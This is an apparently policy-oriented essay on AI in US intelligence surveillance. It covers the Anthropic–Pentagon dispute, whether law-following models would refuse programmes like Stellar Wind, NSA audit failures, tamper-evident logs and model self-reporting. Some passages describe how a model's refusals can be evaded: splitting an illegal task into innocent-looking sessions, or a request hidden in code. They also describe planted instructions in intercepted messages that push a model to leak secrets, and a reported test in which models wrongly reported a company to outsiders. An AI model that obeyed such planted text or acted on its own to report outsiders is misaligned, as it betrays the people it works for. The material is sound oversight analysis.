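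According to Lin's order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside suppliers to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution. Anthropic had built Claude Gov for intelligence work and advertised it as less likely to refuse classified material.

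In another incident, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad, which press reports in the court record identified as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The incident did not involve a refusal by the model, but Michael wrote that the executive's question made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

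### Illegal acts, unwelcome acts and broken promises

Public argument about the dispute often treated three different limits as one.

| Limit | Who sets it | What enforces it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses illegal acts | Congress and the courts, as the developer understands them | The model's training | Declining to intercept calls that require a court order |
| The model refuses lawful acts that its developer thinks harmful | The developer | Training and filters | Commercial Claude refusing the CDC's prompts |
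| The contract forbids a use | The supplier and the agency | Negotiation or a lawsuit, once somebody notices a breach | Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans |

Anthropic's two limits were contract terms. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. An official who broke the ban on mass surveillance might therefore have received good answers from Claude.

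The D.C. Circuit, however, stressed that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude. Both courts can be right, because a company can train a model to refuse some uses and forbid others only by contract. The difference matters for the insider check because a refusal can stop an abuse that nobody outside the agency knows about, whereas a contract term helps only if somebody, probably an insider, tells the supplier about the breach.

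A single request can also violate all three limits. If an agency asked a model to track every critic of the president, the request might violate the First Amendment, the developer's policy and the contract. The limits differ when the law is out of date or does not cover the request.

### The data that agencies can buy

American agencies buy information about Americans that they would need a court order to demand. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to location data it bought from brokers. The NSA has acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet traffic, though not the content of messages.

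Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Yet the department fought a contract term that forbids it. The term could still matter because lawyers can call buying personal records lawful and not count it as surveillance, a distinction the people whose records are bought would probably not notice. Amodei argued in his statement of 26 February that AI could combine scattered purchased records into a detailed picture of anybody's life. Previously, an agency would have needed an enormous staff to read them.

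In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered near the end of the talks to accept Anthropic's terms if the company removed a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. This is one side's account, and Amodei wrote it in anger. If it is accurate, purchased data was close to the centre of the dispute.

A law-following model would probably analyse such data, because no court has clearly forbidden it. A contract term could forbid it quickly but only for one supplier's model, whereas Congress could forbid it for everyone. The House passed a bill in April 2024 that would have required a court order for many of these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. Opponents of company limits can reasonably point out that Anthropic was asking for a rule that Congress had considered and not enacted. Anthropic's supporters can reply that no law requires a company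 to sell the government everything the law permits.

### Would a law-following model have refused Stellar Wind?

Stellar Wind, President Bush's warrantless surveillance program after September 11, is a hard test for a law-following model because officials had a secret legal opinion approving it. If the NSA had owned such a model at the time, an official could have ordered it to select and record international calls between Americans and suspected members of al-Qaeda without seeking the surveillance court's approval.

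A model that knew only the statutes would have had good reason to refuse, and it could have found the relevant provisions faster than a new lawyer at the agency. FISA made it a crime for officials to conduct electronic surveillance that no statute authorised, and Congress had declared FISA and the criminal wiretap law the exclusive means of conducting it. FISA even covered wartime, allowing surveillance without a court order for fifteen days after a declaration of war.

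The official then shows it the November 2001 opinion. The model's answer depends on how its designers have told it to treat such documents.

A model told to accept the Justice Department's reading of the law, as most executive officials do, would go ahead with the surveillance. It would behave like the people who ran the programme for more than two years, and it would add nothing to the insider check.

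Suppose instead that the model must assess the order's legality itself. It might detect that the opinion omits the Youngstown decision, but some serious lawyers accept versions of the opinion's claim that the president's wartime powers override FISA. To use invented figures, the model might estimate a 95 per cent chance that the order is illegal before reading the opinion and a 65 per cent chance afterwards. It would still refuse if its designers had told it to do so whenever illegality was more likely than not, but it would obey if they had set the threshold at 80 per cent to avoid obstructing lawful work. Somebody would have to choose that threshold.

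In a third design, the model would stop until a court, or at least a lawyer outside the chain of command, confirmed the legal opinion. This seems the most useful of the three for Stellar Wind, because the White House let so few people read the opinion. Officials would have had to show it to an independent reviewer or switch off the requirement and leave evidence that they had. Waiting for review might have caused serious delays in October 2001, so the design would need an emergency exception with a short time limit, like the one FISA already had for ordinary cases.

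A model that refused in 2001 might still have agreed to much of the same work later, after Jack Goldsmith wrote a more careful legal opinion and the surveillance court began to approve bulk collection. It would almost certainly have helped for years with the telephone programme that Snowden exposed, because judges kept renewing it.

The courts never settled whether the original interceptions were legal. A federal judge in Detroit ruled in 2006 that they were not, but an appeals court threw out the case the next year because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their communications. A model can't look up the answer to such a question. Law-following AI therefore works best against orders that have no plausible legal justification, but officials who want a justification can often find a lawyer to write one.

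### The objections

A model may lack the information needed to tell whether an order is lawful. If the head of the office in the Brussels example asks it to flag every mention of the senator's aide, the request looks like an attempt to spy on an American through a foreigner, but the FBI might have a court order on the aide. People in compartments have the same difficulty, and the usual remedy is to ask. A model could do this better than the woman who reads the mail if the court kept a register that software could use to confirm that an order exists without learning its contents. The model would also have access to the whole mailbox and the instruction to look for the aide, neither of which the maintenance engineer had reason to open. But an official who lies to an analyst about tariffs can also lie to software, so these advantages disappear if the agency controls everything the model receives.

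An agency can also split an illegal task into parts that each look innocent. One session lists the people who write to a foreign consultant, a second summarises their messages, and a third sorts the summaries by name. No single session contains anything to refuse. In one of the earlier tests, a request hidden in computer code got past every model in a similar way. SHAMROCK's managers divided work among people in much the same way. Someone must still plan the division, and that person knows what the parts are for. Refusal can therefore make an abuse more laborious and leave a planner who might disclose it. It gives less protection if the agency's head can plan the work alone in an afternoon.

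The best-supported objection is that models will refuse lawful requests. Suppose an agency sends a model a million requests a year, of which 100 are illegal. The model refuses 90 of those and 1 per cent of the lawful ones, or about 10,000. Fewer than one refusal in a hundred is justified, and staff will soon learn to override all of them. If the model wrongly refused only one lawful request in 10,000, nearly half its refusals would be right. The changes that Anthropic made for the CDC and in Claude Gov suggest that developers can reduce such errors a good deal for a particular customer. Limiting refusals to a short list of serious crimes would also help, and a named official could override the remaining refusals in writing.

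One company's refusal cannot prevent unlawful surveillance if the government can replace it with a competitor that complies. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Hegseth told Anthropic he had other vendors, and that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. But replacing Anthropic was slow and public. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and reportedly used it in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, and the public learned from the dispute what each side wanted. It would be better to require every supplier's models to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues want this written into law, so that an agency could not switch to a more obedient model. An agency could still run an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would then be breaking a law about its software as well as the law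 on surveillance, and the people who installed the model would know.

The objection that unelected companies should not set limits on the government is much weaker when a model refuses illegal acts than when it refuses lawful ones, because Congress wrote the limits on illegal acts. But a developer would still have to decide how its model interprets a disputed statute, so a few engineers and lawyers in San Francisco could end up settling questions that belong to judges. Publishing the model's legal instructions and letting courts or Congress correct them would reduce that power. An "all lawful uses" clause would also leave interpretation to unelected people, such as the lawyer who wrote the 2001 opinion.

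## Could logs, automatic alerts and outside auditors do the insider's work?

Logs and outside reviewers can do part of the insider's work. For years they have caught employees who broke surveillance rules, without help from a whistleblower. They compare what someone did with what the rules allowed, so they catch an analyst who spies on his girlfriend more easily than a secret programme that judges have approved. AI could make the comparison easier, because an agency can record everything a model does. But the agency would control most of the recording unless Congress arranged otherwise.

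### Twelve cases of private spying

The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) sent Senator Chuck Grassley a list of 12 proven cases since 2003 in which staff deliberately misused the agency's interception systems. Eight involved a current or former partner. One woman suspected her husband of an affair after finding a foreign number in his phone and had the agency intercept calls on that number, which also captured his voice. A member of the military searched for a country's phone numbers to help him learn its language.

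Five cases came out through the employee's own admission or a polygraph test, and audits found four. The NSA's compliance office found one, a colleague reported one, and the inspector general did not explain how an agency discovered the last. Audits could be much quicker than waiting for a confession. One man searched for six of his ex-girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access. Four days later, he was caught in a review of the audit log, which automatically records who did what on the system and when. Another employee admitted in 2011, before a polygraph, to a search he had made in 2004. A third employee listened to women's calls for about five years, until one of the women grew suspicious and told a government employee, who reported it.

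All four audit findings date from 2005 or later, so auditing may have improved. But it still missed a woman who had intercepted her boyfriend's phone. The NSA learned of this in 2011, when she mentioned it during an investigation of something else. Nobody knows how many similar cases went undetected. Seven of the 12 employees resigned or retired before anyone disciplined them, and the inspector general listed no prosecutions.

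In one case, an analyst reading a legitimate target's messages learned that the target had a relative in the United States, and searched for information about the relative. An audit caught this. An audit would be less likely to catch the Brussels order, because the head of the office can read the aide's emails in the consultant's mailbox without searching for the aide's name. The people in the 12 cases also appear to have acted for themselves, and nothing in the list suggests that a superior ordered any of the misuse.

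### An alert system that broke the court's rules

In January 2009, the government discovered that some of the NSA's software had violated court orders every day for more than two and a half years. The surveillance court had let the agency collect Americans' telephone records in bulk since May 2006, on the condition that staff consult them only about a number they had specific grounds to link to a terrorist group. But NSA software compared each day's new records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts, and alerted them to any match. Of the 17,835 numbers on the list that January, only 1,935 had met the court's standard, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009).

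Justice Department lawyers found the problem by emailing the NSA to check that they had understood how the list worked. They sent the email on 9 January, the same day they attended a briefing at the agency. The NSA confirmed most of their understanding on 14 January, and the department told the court the next day, according to its *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009).

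Nobody at the NSA had hidden the alert list from colleagues. The agency's lawyers approved the procedure in May 2006, and a careful reader could have seen that the list included unapproved numbers. Some staff believed that the court's condition covered only records already in the archive, a reading that the judge, Reggie Walton, wrote "strains credulity". An NSA lawyer wrote in a draft report to the court that every number on the list had met the court's standard. He asked colleagues to check that everything in the draft was true, but nobody corrected the error, and the agency repeated it in later reports. The NSA told the court that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

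This is a strong case for outside auditors, because the people who knew the software apparently never compared it closely with the court's order, and visitors noticed the mismatch in an afternoon. But it took more than two years for visitors who could recognize the mismatch to get a briefing that revealed it.

The NSA's technical fixes did not work well either. In April 2008, 31 analysts searched the telephone records without realising it, using 2,373 unapproved numbers. The agency changed its search tool so that analysts had to switch on access to those records deliberately. One analyst never installed the new version, and two others searched with another 280 unapproved numbers after the change. When the NSA tried to repair the alert list in January 2009, it loaded the wrong list and had to shut the system down. Its engineers then found a second tool that had been using unapproved numbers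 since 2006. Separately, the agency discovered that a filter meant to prevent excessive collection at one site had not worked since the site opened six months earlier.

Walton did not accept new software as proof that the NSA had solved the problem. On 2 March 2009 he barred the agency from searching the records for intelligence without the court's approval in each case, except to prevent an imminent threat to life. The NSA reported further violations on 30 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

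### The FBI searches that reviewers could not count

Justice Department lawyers also review the FBI's searches of Section 702 data. From about 2016 they noticed a sharp rise in improper searches, and found tens of thousands between 2019 and 2021 that came from staff running many search terms at once. Improper searches have covered protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026). The FBI gradually introduced written justifications and advance approval. Since April 2024, the department has had to review, within 180 days, every search the FBI labels as concerning an American.

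The results look good. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that reviewers judged 127 of 9,089 such searches improper in the first year, or 1.4 per cent. Thirty-seven of these were typing errors, and in 18 the employee lacked enough facts to justify the search. FBI field offices reported only four more improper searches themselves, so without the outside reviewers almost none of these breaches would have been reported to the court. The inspector general relied on the reviewers' legal judgements and did not check individual searches.

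However, reviewers can examine only the searches that a system records. One FBI filtering tool let staff pick a target's contact from a list and read that person's messages, and the FBI had not counted these selections. In February 2025 the Justice Department concluded that each selection was a search. It had no historical data, so it could not tell whether past searches had been proper, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The compliance rate of 98.6 per cent does not cover those searches. The FBI switched the tool off.

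The Brennan Center, relying on press reports of a classified March 2026 ruling, says that the FBI kept using another such filter, seemingly with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had comparable tools. If the department did approve the filter, it helped decide what its own auditors would not see.

Missing records also make the official totals hard to interpret. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reported that the FBI's count rose from 5,518 to 7,413. The FBI may have searched for more Americans, but some of the increase could have come from staff returning to the recorded search page after the first filter disappeared.

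### A log that an agency cannot quietly edit

Forethought's 2026 proposals would extend these checks to the government's use of AI. They would have agencies log that use comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. Software would automatically flag suspicious behaviour to an outside body, ideally a court or congressional committee. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would get more capacity to examine AI in national security. It is not clear how much of this exists now. In 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, urged the PCLOB to ask whether intelligence agencies' AI systems had audit logs, and how often supervisors reviewed them (EPIC (2024)).

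Suppose the NSA had such a system when the head of the office gave the Brussels order to a model. The log would record the head's account, the exact instructions, the version of the model, every message it opened and everything it sent back. It would also have to show whether a person or a program took each action. The FBI, for example, could not establish how many messages it had kept too long after an automatic alert wrongly marked them as empty, because it couldn't distinguish the alert's marks from other marks.

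A good log would preserve instructions that often go unrecorded when people work for people. The head might tell an analyst in a corridor to look out for the aide's name, but he would have to give a model that instruction in writing or in recorded speech. Forethought argues that AI is in principle easier to audit than people because models write out their reasoning and create records automatically. The instructions a model received and the data it opened are probably better evidence than its written reasoning, which can omit what led to its answer.

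Next, the agency must be unable to change the log without anyone noticing. Forethought's post doesn't explain how, but there is a standard method. A mathematical function turns any text into a short string of characters, a kind of fingerprint, and altering one letter of the text produces a completely different string. The system calculates a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

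fingerprint of entry 2 = H(fingerprint of entry 1, text of entry 2)

H is the function. If the head later deletes the aide's name from entry 2, that entry's fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. He could hide the change by recalculating the chain, so the agency would have to send the latest fingerprint to the surveillance court every hour. The court would not learn any secrets from the fingerprints, but an inspector could later check the log against them. The head would then have at most an hour to rewrite an entry undetected. The method can't show that an entry was true when the system made it, or that the system recorded every action.

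A second program would then read the log and flag suspicious entries. It might flag the Brussels order, because it could compare the statement about tariffs with the instruction to forward every mention of the aide and detect the mismatch. It should come from a different developer than the first model, since related models can miss the same problems.

Someone would still have to read the flags. The 9,089 FBI searches came to about 25 a day. If AI agents at an agency took a million actions a day and the program flagged one in a thousand, people would receive 1,000 flags a day, 40 times the number of FBI searches. They could raise the threshold to get fewer flags, but they might then miss a subtle abuse like the Brussels order.

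An alert must reach somebody the agency doesn't control, but even an independent recipient depends on the agency for context. In its 2025 opinion, the surveillance court questioned an automated NSA search system, and the government replied that its lawyers had found the searches compliant. The court thought the evidence did not fully support that claim, and it then asked the government for more information.

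Each part of this machinery would have its own off switch.

| Part | Who could disable or avoid it | What might reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | An administrator who runs a model on a separate computer, or a lawyer who decides that an activity needs no record | More computer use than the log explains |
| Fingerprints | A manager who stops sending them to the court | A missing hourly delivery |
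| Flagging | Whoever sets the program's rules and threshold | Test cases planted by the court that raise no flag |
| Delivery | An agency head who claims that a flag is too secret to share | A gap in the numbering of flags |
| Outside review | A president who fires inspectors, or a Congress that withholds staff and money | Often nothing, unless a reviewer speaks up |

The test cases matter because a broken alarm gives no warning that it has failed, and the NSA's failed filter gave none for six months. The problem in the last row is harder to fix, and it can arise without anyone tampering with software. In March 2025, when the FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, its staff learned of a proposed reorganisation that would remove its assistant director's post and make the office part of another division.

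### Should a model report what it sees?

The model that receives an order may understand it better than a program that reads the log afterwards, so the model could also report abuse itself. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that AI agents should sometimes do this, because machines now hold secrets and process more data than people can monitor. They reject "random snitching", such as emails to whichever authority a model chooses. One of their examples is a smart house that detects marijuana in a teenager's room and calls the police.

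Anthropic is more cautious and wants Claude, for now, to rule out reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission. Its constitution for Claude accepts that such reports might be justified in principle, after Claude has tried other options. But the company thinks that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for such reports. The test in which models tried to report a company for releasing clean water supports that caution. However, a model that may only object to its user gives little protection when that user is committing the abuse.

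A middle course is to approve a reporting channel in advance. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude use a designated channel if someone with the authority to do so has permitted it. In the channel Slavkovik and colleagues describe, a model would normally report first to an internal compliance office. If the office failed to act, the case could go to an independent auditor and then a regulator. In an urgent case, the model could skip the first step. The system would treat a report as protected only after checking that the model had proper access to the information, alleged serious wrongdoing, made a coherent claim and did not contradict reliable evidence. It would treat any other breach of secrecy as an unauthorised disclosure.

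These rules would have to change to suit an intelligence agency. They cover reports about the organisation that makes or deploys a model, but treat reports about its users as a separate question of confidentiality. The head of the office in the Brussels example is a user, though his order is also an act of the agency. The evidence test is a bigger problem, because if the system treats the approved form as reliable, the statement about tariffs could make a true report about the aide fail the test. If the compliance office answers to the head of the agency, an early report could also warn the people responsible.

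Besides wasting time, a false report from a model could cause an innocent analyst to lose access to her work during the investigation. The outside body should therefore treat a model's report as a reason to investigate, and should not suspend anyone on that basis alone.

Forged evidence is a particular danger at an agency that intercepts messages, because its adversaries write much of what its models read. A foreign intelligence service could include in its own emails a fake NSA memo describing illegal surveillance, then wait for the agency's model to report it. Many such reports could make a genuine one hard to find. If the model could write to addresses outside the agency, hidden instructions in an intercepted message might make it send secrets there. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could exploit a reporting channel.

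In a safer arrangement, the machine could send only the numbers of the relevant log entries, over a classified network, to one fixed recipient. An investigator with the right clearance would look up the entries and check whether a suspicious instruction came from an official's account or from an intercepted email. Congress would have to decide in advance who could read the entries. An employee who filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard waited months for security instructions that only Gabbard could give, and a machine's report could be delayed in the same way.

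With these safeguards, the model's report would be closer to an alarm than to whistleblowing. Slavkovik and colleagues concede that their proposal is, strictly speaking, more like auditing. They quote a definition of whistleblowing as a "deliberate non-obligatory act of disclosure" that reaches the public record. A model that follows a rule to report to a secret recipient doesn't meet this definition, because its disclosure is obligatory and stays off the public record. The agency could also have the model retrained or remove the reporting tool, so this kind of reporting would need a law that made either change visible to the recipient.

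### Abuse that judges have approved

By March 2009, Judge Walton knew more about the failings of the telephone records programme than most NSA employees did. He knew that nearly all the records concerned people the FBI was not investigating, and wrote that this alone would ordinarily be enough to refuse permission. The government cited three preliminary investigations that had begun with tips from the programme as evidence of its value. Walton was unimpressed, but he let the collection continue because officials had sworn that it was vital to national security.

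An alert system would have had no reason to flag the daily collection of records, because the company was following a court order to hand them over. Auditors found many searches that broke the court's conditions, but it was Edward Snowden who disclosed the collection because he thought it was wrong in itself. A designer could build a model to flag approved programmes that seemed unjust, but would have to specify which judges' decisions to treat as suspect, and few agencies would buy it. An insider can conclude that an approved programme is unjust without anyone having planned for it. She may be mistaken, but disclosure lets courts and voters consider the question.

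Snowden also wanted the public to know. The government did not release Walton's secret order until September 2013, three months after the first articles based on Snowden's files. The NSA's inspector general sent his list of 12 cases to Grassley that month. Much of the public evidence that auditors had been doing their job came out because of Snowden's leak.

The public learned of the March 2026 ruling on filter tools in a similar way, from the New York Times on 9 April (The American Prospect, 2026). The newspaper presumably heard about it from someone with access. A commentary listed on Just Security's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* page later accused the government of breaking the law to hide a court rebuke over the surveillance.

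Congress could require the court to publish a summary of every serious violation by a fixed date, which would make some leaks unnecessary. The government took about six months to release the March 2025 opinion, and it blacked out the name of the FBI's system. If officials miss the deadline or black out the important part, the public will again depend on someone who has read the ruling and is willing to risk prosecution.

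## How could people keep the ability to refuse and disclose?

Legislators could reserve some decisions for people and protect those who object to an order or report it. Several countries already do some of this, though none designed its rules for an agency in which software does most of the work. Employees of technology companies have also become a new group of insiders. They protested before Google's withdrawal in 2018 and Microsoft's in 2025, but they rarely see what an intelligence agency does with their products.

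### Should unelected insiders decide what the public learns?

The political scientist Rahul Sagar doubts that a democracy should be comfortable relying on leakers. In his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he objects that they and the journalists who publish their material are "neither elected by the people nor appointed by their representatives", a line Manosevitz quotes in a review of the same title in the CIA's journal. Anonymity makes this worse, because readers can't tell whether a source is exposing a crime or acting on a grudge.

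Sagar still would not stamp out leaks. Judges and members of Congress depend on the executive for information, so he thinks leaks are the main way they learn of hidden wrongdoing. Another review, Aftergood's *Secrets and Leaks* (2014), lists Sagar's five conditions for a justified leak. The leak must reveal an abuse of authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety and disclose as little as possible. The leaker must also act openly. This lets the public assess her judgement, according to the abstract of Sagar's chapter *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?* Sagar would excuse anonymity if the wrongdoing was gross.

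Two reviewers applied these conditions to Edward Snowden in 2014 and got nearly opposite results. Shafer, in *Live and Let Leak* (2014), thought Snowden failed most of them, partly because all three branches of government had approved the surveillance, and concluded that the conditions were too strict. Aftergood thought he met most, perhaps all, of them. A year later an appeals court ruled that the telephone programme had never been authorised, which supports Aftergood's view, but Snowden could not have known that in advance. The conditions are therefore more useful for judging a leak afterwards than for deciding whether to make one.

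*A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (Benkler, 2014) begins with the agencies' failings rather than the leaker's. Any large organisation makes mistakes that its members have stopped noticing, and secrecy keeps outsiders from correcting them. An insider's conscience can help because it is "uncorrelated with well-behaved organizational processes". Benkler compares leaks driven by conscience to an electric fuse, which blows under too much strain. Leaders can't predict who will object, so they have to assume that somebody might.

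Insiders may object to abuses that official overseers miss, which is a better reason to keep people involved than any claim that insiders judge wisely. Suppose overseers miss 20 of every 100 abuses because they accept the same mistaken legal opinion. An insider with a one in four chance of objecting to any abuse, whatever the overseers think, would catch about five of those 20. Software built to apply the overseers' own rules might catch none, however accurate it was. But the unpredictability of insiders also produces harmful leaks, which is why Benkler would still treat leaking as a crime and offer leakers only a defence at trial.

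### Why governments tolerate leaks

Until recently, American leakers could also rely on the government's reluctance to prosecute. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) counts roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the press in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act, eight of them under President Obama. Officials usually explain the low number by saying that leakers are hard to catch and that a trial would reveal more secrets. Pozen argues that senior officials also benefit from leaks. They plant some stories themselves and half-approve others, which he calls "pleaks". If prosecutors went after every genuine leak, readers would realise that the disclosures left unpunished had official backing.

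In *Creaky Leviathan*, Sagar (2013) replies that experienced observers can often guess who planted a story by asking whom it helps. He attributes the restraint more to legal and technical obstacles and to the political damage from pursuing journalists.

Their disagreement matters more as agencies automate. If Sagar is right, monitoring software that identifies the source of a leak within hours removes one of the obstacles to prosecuting leakers, so prosecutions should become more common. On Pozen's account, some tolerance of leaks will survive, but mainly for the senior people who find them useful. In either case, an engineer who exposes a programme her superiors want to hide can't count on that tolerance.

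### Approval by several people

The research group Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons might need authorisation from more than one person, to make them harder to use against domestic opponents. Congress could apply the idea to surveillance, for example by requiring three people to each enter their own key before a system could search for a politician's name, connect a new source of data or switch off a safeguard. Those people would regain the power to refuse that the Israeli lieutenant had in 2003, because the work could not proceed without them.

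A rule meant to restrain leaders has to apply to their own orders. American nuclear forces have long used a two-person rule, under which nobody may handle or launch a weapon alone. It protects the president from a rogue officer but does not stop the president from ordering a launch on his own. The NSA adopted a similar rule for some administrators after Snowden's disclosures. That rule also protects the agency from its staff, and it makes evidence of abuse harder to gather.

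Britain's "double lock" comes closer. Since the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister and an independent judge must both approve many of the most intrusive warrants. The judges have rarely refused one, which could mean that ministers send them only well-prepared applications or that the judges defer too much.

Requiring more people to sign does little if they all read the same misleading form, as the analysts who checked the Brussels order would have done. The approvers would need to see the head of the office's instructions to the model, including the one to forward every mention of the senator's aide.

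It also matters who picks the officials who must approve an order. Suppose 100 officials are qualified and ten of them would object. If the agency's head chooses three, he can avoid all ten. If the system draws three at random, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98), or about 27 per cent. Drawing ten would raise it to 67 per cent but take up ten people's time. The system must also prevent the head from quietly drawing again after a refusal.

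Such approvals would have to be rare. The Israeli officers who spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender flagged could say no, but they had too many names to consider each one carefully.

### A duty to report

Engineers and administrators will probably remain after many analysts have gone, but few of them know surveillance law. An agency could teach them the legal limits on the systems they maintain and require them to report apparent breaches. This might have helped with the NSA's unlawful alert list, because an engineer who compared the court's order with the code could have noticed within weeks that they didn't match.

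Part of this duty already exists in the Pentagon's intelligence oversight rules, which cover the NSA and require staff to report activities that may be unlawful. In December 2014, after a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union, the NSA published years of the resulting reports it had sent to a presidential oversight board, with many passages blacked out. They mostly describe mistakes, such as a mistyped address or a foreign target who turned out to be in the United States. Such reports are useful, but a duty to report illegality would not have exposed the telephone programme, because the staff who ran it had been told that judges had approved it.

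A duty to report abuse might make doing so feel less like disloyalty, since an engineer could tell her colleagues that she had no choice. But an agency might use the duty to punish a hesitant employee for reporting late, and frightened staff might report so many trivial things that nobody reads the reports properly. Constantin Bucur faced a worse problem in Romania, where the law required him to report crimes but forbade him to disclose the interceptions that proved them.

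An engineer would also need someone to ask whether a programme is legal. The White House kept the 2001 legal opinion behind Stellar Wind even from the NSA's lawyers, so an engineer could not have learned from training whether that programme was legal. A lawyer outside the agency, with security clearance and a deadline for answering in writing, would help more than further training.

### Direct access to someone independent

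Forethought also wants national security whistleblowers to be able to talk to Congress. American employees can now do so only after going through an inspector general and, in some cases, waiting for instructions from the Director of National Intelligence. Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands already have independent bodies that can hear from insiders without such instructions, and the Danish body used one insider's material to warn the public.

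A new law could let any cleared employee, including one who works for a supplier, take a complaint straight to named staff on the intelligence committees, so the Director could not delay it. The staff would have secure rooms to receive complaints. But a committee may learn of an abuse and do little about it. In May 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He knew about the telephone programme but felt he could not describe it, and the public learned of it from Snowden two years later.

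Members of Congress have more freedom to disclose secrets than Wyden used. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for it. A member who did this today would still risk losing access to classified information.

The House intelligence committee can also vote to publish classified information. Its Republican majority did so in January 2018, over a memo that accused the FBI of misleading the surveillance court about a former Trump adviser. The memo came out on 2 February, after President Trump declassified it. Democrats called it a partisan distortion. The following year, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to the court. The committee had acted for partisan reasons but had still found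 a real problem. An insider whose complaint embarrasses the majority's president would have less hope of a vote.

### A defence at trial

Under Benkler's proposal, a leaker would have a defence if she showed that a reasonable person could see the exposed conduct as illegal or as a serious systemic failure, that she took reasonable steps to limit the harm, and that she chose a route likely to reach the public. Prosecutors could defeat this defence only with clear and convincing evidence of a specific, imminent and substantial harm that outweighed the expected benefits. They could not count damage to the country's reputation from the wrongdoing itself, because otherwise the worst crimes would be the most dangerous to expose.

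Benkler would presume that exposing abusive surveillance was reasonable, so the woman who reads the consultant's mail would start in a strong position. The defence would not cover everyone who talks to the press. In 1984 Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, gave satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to a military magazine and said he wanted Americans to support more defence spending. Benkler would exclude him because the photographs exposed no American wrongdoing.

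Snowden's case would be harder to decide. Benkler accepts that copying everything can be quicker and harder to detect than picking out the relevant files. A leaker who copied everything could still satisfy him by giving the files to a news organisation with experience of handling secrets. The defence that Britain's Law Commission proposed would be less likely to cover such a leak.

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers*, the Espionage Act produced only one conviction for giving information to the press in the twentieth century. Courts have convicted many more people since then without weighing what the public gained. *The Public Interest Defense* reports that law professor Heidi Kitrosser has proposed that judges weigh this themselves instead of accepting the government's claims of harm. Even narrower reforms to protect journalists have failed to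 gain support in Congress. Canada has a stricter defence of this kind, but it is not known to have helped anyone yet.

Benkler expects his version of the defense to embolden leakers only a little, since a defendant would still risk prison if the jury disagreed. The defense may matter more at a closely monitored agency, because someone who expects investigators to find her within days will care a great deal about what she can say in court.

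### What Google's staff won and lost

A supplier's employees can refuse too, by declining to build something or by leaving. In 2018 several Google employees resigned and thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir.

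Google deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. In April 2024 the company had dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) reports that more than 560 employees, about two-fifths of them in the AI division, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai in April 2026 to refuse all classified work. A third of the signatories withheld their names. Google had a classified agreement with the Pentagon within days of the request.

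Some staff had tried quieter methods. Turner describes lobbying Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and writing limits for government contracts that experts in surveillance law had reviewed (*Why I Left Google DeepMind*). By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, nobody evaluated his proposal, and the company then signed the deal. In June, Collins reported that a director had left over the contracts (*'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). Sofia Liguori, who had joined to work on electricity grids, resigned in October. She had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the deal (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that the BBC had found others who had left or were preparing to leave (*Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under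 Scrutiny*, 2026).

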